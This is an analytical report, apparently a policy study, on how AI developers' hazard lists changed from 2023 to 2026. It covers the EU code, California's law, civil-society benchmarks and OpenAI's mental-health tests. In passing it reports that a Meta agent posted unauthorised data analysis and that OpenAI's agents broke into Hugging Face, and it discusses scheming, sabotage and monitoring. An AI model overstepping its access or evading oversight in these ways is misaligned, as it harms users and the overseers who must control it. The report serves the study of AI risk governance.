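Meta is the closest thing to a comparison case because it refused to sign the EU's code. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates version 1.1 of Meta's framework to 14 July 2025, four days after the EU published the code. According to METR, the framework still had no separate entry for manipulation that December, although its cyber category included fraud and scams, which usually involve deceiving someone. Brookings counts Meta among the companies subject to California's law, but Meta can comply with that law without a separate entry for manipulation.

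One would expect this pattern if the code had caused the additions, but one company is a weak control. Meta already had a short list and a low opinion of the EU's approach, and might have ignored manipulation under any rules.

The code explains why manipulation returned to developers' lists better than it explains what they did about it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code, but only Google DeepMind, which had done the most visible research on how to test for the hazard, put a threshold in its main framework. That research alone did not persuade the other two to add one. OpenAI could have used Google DeepMind's published methods but still left its tier empty, which suggests that its judgement of the hazard had changed little since 2025.

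### Whether a compliance document counts for as much

One advantage of a compliance document over a voluntary framework is that the company cannot drop an entry whenever it likes. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025 by publishing a new version. If it removed manipulation from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it would break the code it had signed and would have to show the EU that it was meeting its duties some other way. Anthropic argued similarly that California's law prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies.

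Even when a hazard is hard to remove from a developer's list, listing it may require the developer to do very little. Suppose a new model could talk almost anyone into handing over their savings. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the model would have been rated Critical, and the company would have had to stop training the model until the company had reduced the risk. The current *Preparedness Framework* does not track this capability, so it requires neither a test nor a halt. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI would have to consider the risk, but it has not set a level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Google DeepMind would at least need a safety case before releasing the model, provided it had identified personal finance as a high-stakes setting, which its experiments suggest it would.

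The two kinds of document also have different editors. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* and helps decide which ones are required. The company's safety staff can propose changes, but the annual review begins with factors the lawyers consider, such as new laws and guidance. Changes made this way will probably reflect the regulator's demands more closely than the latest persuasion research.

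For now, OpenAI's compliance entry on manipulation carries much less weight than a tracked category in its main framework. The EU's AI Office could change that by using its enforcement powers to demand the missing tiers.

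## Civil-society bodies and their broader lists of harms

Manipulation returned to developers' hazard lists because of a law. Non-profits and campaign groups can't impose a list, but several have proposed much longer ones that include harms to children, workers and individual users. AI companies helped to write some of these proposals and have acted on parts of them, mostly through usage policies and routine tests.

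### Partnership on AI's 16 risks

Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities, media organisations and civil-society groups. It released draft guidance for developers on 24 October 2023, eight days before the Bletchley summit. Partnership on AI (2023) describes a year of meetings and workshops and names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations whose people contributed. The non-profit's board included people from Meta, IBM and Intel.

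Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) includes a map of 16 risks. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can build products on.) The map covers bioweapons and cyberattacks, but also bias, hate speech, disinformation, fake intimate images, surveillance, environmental damage, effects on jobs, and the treatment of the workers who label training data. It separates "known" risks, which people have observed and understand reasonably well, from "speculative" ones. Although it is much longer than developers' lists, it has no entry for loss of control, a hazard that developers take seriously.

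Partnership on AI's guidelines for a company depend on the model's capability and how the company plans to release it. Its website offers three levels of capability and four kinds of release, and each combination produces a different selection from 22 guidelines. A company that openly releases a narrow model, such as a music generator, gets ten guidelines, while one that offers a frontier model through a controlled interface gets all 22, including human-rights checks and the disclosure of severe risks to the labour market. Most guidelines have a minimum standard, such as paying data workers more than the local living wage. In November 2024, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) added recommendations for companies that adapt models, host them or build applications with them.

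OpenAI published its first framework two months after the draft guidance, with only four tracked categories. People from the company had contributed to the Partnership's work, so OpenAI presumably knew about the longer list and chose a shorter one. In the introduction to its later framework for regulators, OpenAI credits METR's early proposal for safety policies and two risk-management standards, but not the Partnership. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, made a narrower request. It asked six large developers for better safeguards where other companies use their models, such as a way for end users to report problems. In a follow-up report, it found that none had made the recommended changes.

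### AILuminate's twelve categories

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots respond safely to dangerous or improper requests. It is an industry association in the same US tax category as the Frontier Model Forum, although academics also sit on its board. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that anyone could join the working group, which chose the hazards by consensus. Most members were researchers and engineers, and employees of Google, Meta and Nvidia helped write the paper.

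The group settled on twelve categories. Four cover violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sexual crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. The other eight are indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy, misuse of intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, health, money or law. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts per language private for the official test. Other AI models judge the chatbot's responses, and the chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

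Only the weapons category clearly overlaps with what most frameworks track. Even there, AILuminate measures whether a finished product complies with harmful requests, while developers often test what a model can do with its refusals removed. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon, but always refused, would score well on AILuminate and could still cross OpenAI's High threshold.

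AILuminate also misses some slower harms that one might expect a broader list to include. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated conversations. A chatbot that made a lonely user more dependent over six months could get a good grade. The first version had no category for bias, which the group was still exploring. MLCommons doesn't set a minimum grade for release, so a developer can use the benchmark without accepting any limit.

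### Grades for current harms

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes grades for companies whether or not they cooperate. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. Current harms count as much toward the overall grade as existential safety, which is a company's readiness to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

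The current-harms domain has nine indicators. Four are safety benchmarks, and three cover privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, and protection against customers retraining a model to remove its safeguards. The other two, which the Institute added in 2026, cover how companies respond to major safety incidents and how they govern military use. The table compares the grades for current harms with those for safety frameworks.

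| Company | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework, yet they scored higher on current harms than Meta and xAI, which do have one. Nine companies are too few to prove much, but the grades suggest that having a framework is a poor guide to how a company handles everyday harms. Changes over time are harder to interpret. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to D-, but this may partly reflect the new indicators. The Institute also concedes that it probably understates the real harm because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

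One reviewer accused developers of using an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and of not discussing how they chose their risks. The Institute's recommendations don't address these criticisms. They mostly ask for measurable thresholds, better oversight and firmer promises to pause from the five companies that have frameworks. The Institute asks only xAI to test for more dangerous capabilities, in areas such as automated AI research that other leading developers already track. Five of the nine companies answered the Institute's survey, but the Institute doesn't claim that its grades led any of them to add a hazard.

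### The child-safety commitments

Outside groups have had more success with child sexual abuse material. In April 2024, Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology, announced that AI companies had committed to a set of principles. Thorn (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the first signatories. Eight companies, including Anthropic and part of Amazon, helped write the principles, and a charitable foundation supported Thorn's work on them.

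The signatories promised to remove abuse material from their training data and to test, within the law, whether their models could produce it. They also promised to address the risk of training on both pictures of children and adult sexual content, which a model can combine into abuse images unlike any in its training data. A week later, 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* said that the collaboration so far amounted to a white paper.

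The companies have since reported some substantial work. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the first annual progress report, relays Google's statement that in 2025 it found abuse material in data it was preparing for training and reported it to the authorities. Google had also written more than 19,000 test prompts on child safety. Anthropic reported 859 instances of abuse material that its systems had detected in users' submissions. Meta pointed out that US law limits its tests, because creating such material is illegal even to check a safeguard.

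It is hard to tell how much of this the commitments caused. Google described the principles as complementing work it was already doing, and Thorn did not verify the companies' reports. The clearest evidence of influence concerns Civitai, a website that hosts image-generating models made by others. In July 2024 Thorn told Civitai that it still needed to check the images its service produced. Thorn (2025) reports that Civitai had begun doing so by January 2025. The largest developers faced less of this scrutiny because companies could choose whether Thorn analysed the gap between their promises and their actions. In the report's chapter on developing models, that analysis covers Civitai, Mistral and two smaller companies, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

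xAI offers a rough comparison, since it is not on Thorn's list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok chatbot had generated abuse material on a large scale. That is what one would expect if the commitments worked, but a company that cared less about the problem would also have been less likely to sign.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) also claims that the group helped get abuse material treated as a systemic risk in the EU code. This overstates the result, because the code only requires signatories to consider whether the material is one. The commitments have changed developers' training data, product filters, usage rules and tests, but have not led any leading company to make abuse material a tracked category.

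### OpenAI's mental-health tests

In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard safety tests for future models. Emotional reliance includes attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's real relationships. OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm.

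More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors had worked with OpenAI over the previous few months. They wrote ideal answers, rated real ones and advised on the approach. OpenAI says it defined the problems itself and that the clinicians "validated our areas of focus", so the clinicians probably influenced the content of the tests more than the choice of subjects. Lawsuits may have influenced that choice more. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, had already sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had weakened its safeguards over time.

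OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains the first results. Its table shows the share of difficult test conversations in which the model avoided a prohibited response.

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 90.6% | 95.9% |

On mental health, the failure rate fell by about 90% from the August model to the October model. The clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o and found only 39% fewer undesirable answers. One would expect the improvement over GPT-4o to be the larger of the two, because OpenAI had said that the August model already handled such emergencies better than GPT-4o. The clinicians judged a different set of conversations, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but their figure is probably the safer guide.

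OpenAI has continued to seek advice on the subject. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions a Council on Well-Being and AI, and *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) announced a partnership in August. But OpenAI groups the new tests with those for hate speech and harassment. Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the framework for regulators includes emotional reliance or mental-health emergencies among its categories.

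### Many small harms and one large one

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so if the rates had stayed the same, that would be about 630,000 and 1.35 million people a week. A bad response could therefore reach many such users, though the figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

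If a chatbot with 900 million users contributed each year to the deaths of five users in every million, the total would be 4,500 deaths a year. That is enough to meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands. It is less clear whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Each death would be both, but the total would build up slowly, and OpenAI could correct the model along the way. The framework for regulators sets a much lower threshold of 50 deaths, but they must arise from a single incident, so the 4,500 separate deaths would not meet it.

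Whether a hazard is a tracked category affects what OpenAI must do after a bad test result. If its next model scored 90% on emotional reliance instead of 97.6%, the model would fail about four times as often in the hard test cases. OpenAI might well delay the release, but its framework would not require it to. If emotional reliance were a tracked category, OpenAI would have had to set thresholds for it in advance, and a bad enough result could oblige it to halt development.

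A halt would sometimes be the wrong remedy, though. If OpenAI had held back its October model because 7.4% of its answers on mental health still failed, people in distress would have kept using the August model, which failed ten times as often. When a product is already causing harm, requiring the company to repair or withdraw it by a deadline would be more useful. The Partnership comes closest with a guideline that companies should retire models according to "well-defined criteria", but it lets the companies set those criteria.

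### The argument over the definition

Developers argue that a framework needs a narrow definition of harm to work. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. The Forum's emphasis on sudden or irreversible harm rests on similar reasoning. If a poor score on any of the Partnership's 16 risks could stop a training run, a company would have a strong incentive to set every threshold too high to ever take effect. Some of these harms are also a matter of judgement, which makes them an unreliable basis for a decision worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another about whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

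Civil-society groups object that this definition reserves the strongest protections for disasters that may never happen, while people are already being hurt. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on a Partnership on AI steering committee, welcomed the 2023 guidance but said that documented harms urgently needed updated regulation. The groups that wrote to the EU about its code made much the same complaint. Known harms also provide real cases to measure, an advantage that developers claim to value. OpenAI built usable tests for emotional reliance within months, but it still can't properly test for nuclear weapons development.

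The developers' argument is good against halting development over every harm, but much weaker against setting thresholds. OpenAI could promise, for instance, to restrict ChatGPT's companionship features if clinicians judged more than a set share of its responses to vulnerable users to be harmful. The company could do this without stopping training or treating loneliness as being as severe as a pandemic, and it already collects most of the data it would need.

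Civil-society bodies could have pressed more clearly for levels of harm at which a company must act. They have specified many harms but very few such levels. Industry membership may be part of the reason, because a consensus body that includes Google and Meta will agree more easily that privacy matters than on when a product must be withdrawn. Membership can't be the whole explanation, since the Future of Life Institute grades companies without their consent and hasn't proposed such levels for current harms either.

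## Developers' lists compared, 2023 to 2026

Together, the latest frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI cover the same five hazards as the companies' first frameworks did. The average list is now slightly longer, and the lists are slightly more alike, but both results depend on how one counts.

### What counts as a category

The five categories are weapons (any part of CBRN), cyberattacks, automated AI research, loss of control (including autonomous replication, scheming and sabotage) and manipulation (including persuasion). A developer covers a category if its main framework sets thresholds or tests for the hazard, under any heading. OpenAI's Research Categories don't count, and neither do the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for regulators.

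Scheming and automated AI research fall into different categories because a model could deceive its developers without being good at research, and an obedient model could still speed up research dangerously.

Headings would be a poor basis for the count because one heading can cover several hazards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, points out that Google DeepMind merged its domains for AI research and misalignment in April 2026. This shortened the list of headings, but Google still has a capability level for stealth and situational awareness and others for AI research. OpenAI's first framework likewise covered two of the five categories under the heading "model autonomy".

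| Developer | Versions compared | Weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dec 2023, Apr 2025 | both | both | both | first only | first only |
| Anthropic | Sep 2023, Jul 2026 | both | neither | latest only | both | neither |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, Apr 2026 | both | both | both | both | latest only |
| Meta | Feb 2025, 2026 | both | both | neither | latest only | neither |
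| Microsoft | Feb 2025, Feb 2026 | both | both | both | latest only | latest only |
| Amazon | Feb 2025, unchanged in Dec 2025 | both | both | both | neither | neither |
| xAI | Feb 2025, Dec 2025 | both | both | neither | both | neither |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. METR counted cyber operations among the threat models in Anthropic's 2025 policy, but Anthropic has no threshold for them. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had only two headings, malicious use and loss of control, and METR found CBRN and cyber weapons under the first. Microsoft's 2025 entry for "advanced autonomy" counts as AI research only, because the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) gives loss of control its own heading. The 2026 version also appears to have an entry for harmful manipulation.

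Weapons are the only hazard on every list at both dates. The entries for loss of control changed the most. Four of the first lists included loss of control, but by December 2025 only Google DeepMind's and xAI's still did, because OpenAI and Anthropic had downgraded autonomous replication. Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta then added it within a few months of each other in 2026.

OpenAI's first list, published in December 2023, included all five hazards, at least in an early form. None of the seven companies has since added a hazard that OpenAI had not already named.

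### Three figures for each date

Three figures summarise the table: the number of distinct categories across all the lists, the average number of categories per developer, and the average share of categories that two developers have in common. The share for a pair is the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's first lists both included weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and loss of control. OpenAI's also included persuasion, so the lists shared four of five categories, or 80%. OpenAI's latest list has three categories, all of which are on Google DeepMind's list of five, so the overlap has fallen to 60%. However, the lists match completely if one adds the document OpenAI wrote for regulators, which covers manipulation and loss of control.

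Seven developers make 21 such pairs. The table gives the average over all of them, along with the results under two other counting rules.

| Lists compared | Distinct categories | Average per developer | Average common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lists | 5 | 3.1 | 58% |
| Lists in December 2025 | 5 | 3.0 | 62% |
| Latest lists | 5 | 3.6 | 62% |
| First lists, with AI research and loss of control as one category | 4 | 2.9 | 75% |
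| Latest lists, with AI research and loss of control as one category | 4 | 3.1 | 79% |
| Latest lists, plus OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for regulators | 5 | 4.1 | 72% |

The lists did not widen as a group between 2023 and 2026, because the number of distinct categories did not increase. Individual lists got longer in 2026, mostly because developers added loss of control. The common share rose by four percentage points, all before 2026, which is weak evidence of harmonising.

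A four-point difference is small, because one company can move the figure almost as far. If OpenAI had kept its first list, the latest figure would be 65%. Two uncertain entries affect the figure about as much. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, refers to the EU code's safety chapter and may have added manipulation, while Microsoft's apparent entry for manipulation may be something else. The common share is between 61% and 65%, depending on how these two entries are counted.

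Treating AI research and loss of control as one category makes the lists look much more alike at both dates, but the change between the dates is still about four points. Someone could therefore merge the categories and report 79% to show that developers agree, or keep them separate and report 62% to cast doubt on it.

Including the documents for regulators makes a bigger difference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft then all cover the same five hazards, and the common share reaches 72%. Most of the convergence since 2023 is therefore in documents that two companies wrote to satisfy the law. Anthropic says it keeps legal requirements in separate documents so that its main policy doesn't have to address every obligation.

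The count also misses some changes. If nuclear and radiological weapons were a sixth category, it would show that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped tracking them and that Google DeepMind had started, since AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists only biosecurity where the current version has all of CBRN. Anthropic's category for automated research now extends in principle to energy, robotics and weapons development, although the company so far tests only for AI research. The count also depends on which companies are included, because adding Cohere and Nvidia would put discrimination on the combined list.

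### A list from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The laboratory did not sign the Seoul commitments and does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Its framework appeared in the same month as the final EU code and before California passed its law.

The laboratory's companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each has a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" that models should not cross. The researchers tested recent models in all seven areas and found that none had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line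 for persuasion.

The five-category rule puts deception, self-replication and collusion under loss of control, and the Chinese laboratory's list then covers all five categories. It is identical to Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's lists and shares three of the five categories with each of the others. The average overlap is 71%, so the Chinese list is closer to the seven companies' lists than those are to one another. This is partly an artefact, because a list with every category necessarily includes everything on a shorter one. If collusion counts as a separate category, the average falls to 60%.

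Shared evidence explains some of the similarity. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it writes working attack code or changes people's minds, and the Shanghai researchers did their own testing. If models in China and America have similar abilities, careful people in both countries should worry about many of the same things.

They would be less likely to divide up those worries in the same way. Apollo and ARC Evals had turned scheming and self-replication into published tests, and nothing about the models requires a laboratory to give each its own entry while leaving out discrimination and lost jobs. The laboratory probably adopted much of the existing classification. Collusion is the best sign of independent thinking, since none of the seven companies lists it separately.

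Evidence and outside groups' hazard categories probably both shaped the developers' lists, and it may be impossible to separate the two completely because a published test spreads both. For example, a laboratory that runs Apollo's experiment on its own model gets new evidence, but about a hazard that Apollo chose.

### Rival explanations for the changes

Besides outside advice, at least four things could explain the changes in the seven companies' lists: the developers' own findings, incidents, imitation of competitors, and legal duty. The table gives the most likely explanation for each change and the main alternative.

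| Change | Likeliest explanation | Main rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds AI research, Oct 2024 | its own worry about the pace of progress | imitation of Google DeepMind, which had listed it in May |
| OpenAI drops persuasion, Apr 2025 | its own new criteria | imitation of Meta, which partly inspired them |
| OpenAI downgrades replication and related hazards, Apr 2025 | its own doubts about the threat model | imitation of Anthropic, which had downgraded replication six months earlier |
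| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, Sep 2025 | its own experiments and the EU code together | either of them alone |
| Anthropic adds sabotage, Feb 2026 | its own test results | outside research and reviews |
| Microsoft adds loss of control and, apparently, manipulation, Feb 2026 | the EU code | imitation of Google DeepMind |
| Meta adds loss of control, 2026 | California's law | an incident with its own AI agent |

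Anthropic's addition of sabotage is the best-documented case of a company responding to its own findings. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before adding the new threshold, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and that its assessments had become more subjective than it would have liked. It had therefore promised, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, to report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model. The new threshold formalised this practice. METR's review of the trial report may have helped, but Anthropic needed such reports because tests of its models no longer gave a clear answer.

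Meta's addition has more competing explanations than any of the others. Meta presents the new section as a way for protections to keep pace with more capable AI. In March, Harvey (2026) reported in *This Week in AI* that one of Meta's agents had posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum, which set off a serious security alert. The new framework came out weeks later. Meta had also just taken part in METR's study of rogue deployments, and California's law had been in force since January.

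Manipulation, which only the EU code covers, helps to narrow this down. Microsoft, which signed the code, appears to have added both manipulation and loss of control. Meta did not sign, and its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added only loss of control. These additions fit each company's legal position fairly well. However, California's law also names nuclear and radiological weapons, while Meta's framework still covers only chemical and biological ones, so the law can't have dictated the whole list. The agent incident may have made loss of control easier to take seriously.

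xAI shows that a company can list loss of control without any legal pressure, since it did so in February 2025. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) stated that it complied with California's law and covered that law's definition of catastrophic risk, but it kept the same two headings. In this case the law changed what the document was for more than which hazards it named.

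Imitation is hard to rule out for any change after 2023, because the companies openly read one another's policies. Google says the wider discussion of such frameworks has informed its own, and cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, METR, the Forum and a British government paper. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped others would draw inspiration from its policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. It draws mainly on the EU code, and also on METR's comparison of existing frameworks and California's law. A company that filled it in would get a list much like everyone else's without consulting any experts on the hazards. METR warns that it doesn't consider the example state of the art.

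### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, after all seven companies had settled the lists in the table, so the break-in does not explain any of the seven changes. Four months later, OpenAI was still reporting on the same three tracked categories and had not restored loss of control to its list.

It did lead OpenAI to require monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, which is a substantial addition for a hazard it does not formally track.

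In September OpenAI also published a separate procedure for disclosing misbehaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

OpenAI may put loss of control back on its main list, since it plans to revise its framework and involve outside organisations. The break-in would be the obvious explanation, but evaluators will also have been warning the company for three years.

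### What the outsiders held

The ten cases can also be sorted by what the outsiders brought. Most had expertise, and some also had a ready-made test, access to unreleased models, or legal force. The last column gives the main effect that the evidence supports.

| Case | What the outsiders held | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | a public promise without legal force | harmonised: more companies published lists, mostly similar ones |
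| Frontier Model Forum | members' expertise and private information | harmonised definitions more than categories |
| Nuclear experts | expertise, some of it classified | no category added; one classifier at Anthropic |
| Biosecurity experts | expertise and ready tests | reshaped the biological threat model |
| METR and Apollo | ready tests and access | probably widened Anthropic's first list; later affected how it judged its thresholds |
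| Government AI institutes | access, tests and classified knowledge | improved safeguards; no effect shown on lists |
| International AI Safety Report | expertise | no effect shown on lists |
| EU code of practice | legal force | widened and harmonised, largely in documents for regulators |
| Manipulation | legal force, alongside Google DeepMind's own tests | widened several lists, unevenly |
| Civil-society bodies | expertise and public pressure | changed routine tests and product rules; no tracked category |

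New entries are most clearly connected with outside input that has legal force. The EU code is the only outside source that plausibly led several companies to add the same hazard, manipulation, within about a year, though their entries show that they do not all treat it alike.

Having a ready test seems to have mattered more for what a category contains than for whether developers list it. Developers who adopted the biosecurity experts' tests also adopted their ideas about who might misuse a model. The nuclear experts in Vienna had no comparable test, and no company has visibly adopted their threat model. A test didn't guarantee a lasting place on a list, since autonomous replication had one and was still demoted.

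Access contributed the least to the lists. Government institutes and METR used it to make valuable findings, but these mostly concerned hazards that the company had already agreed to look for.

The ten cases are too few, and share too many specialists, to show which of these assets causes which effect. Developers also helped pay for several of the tests, so a hazard may have had a good test because companies already cared about it.
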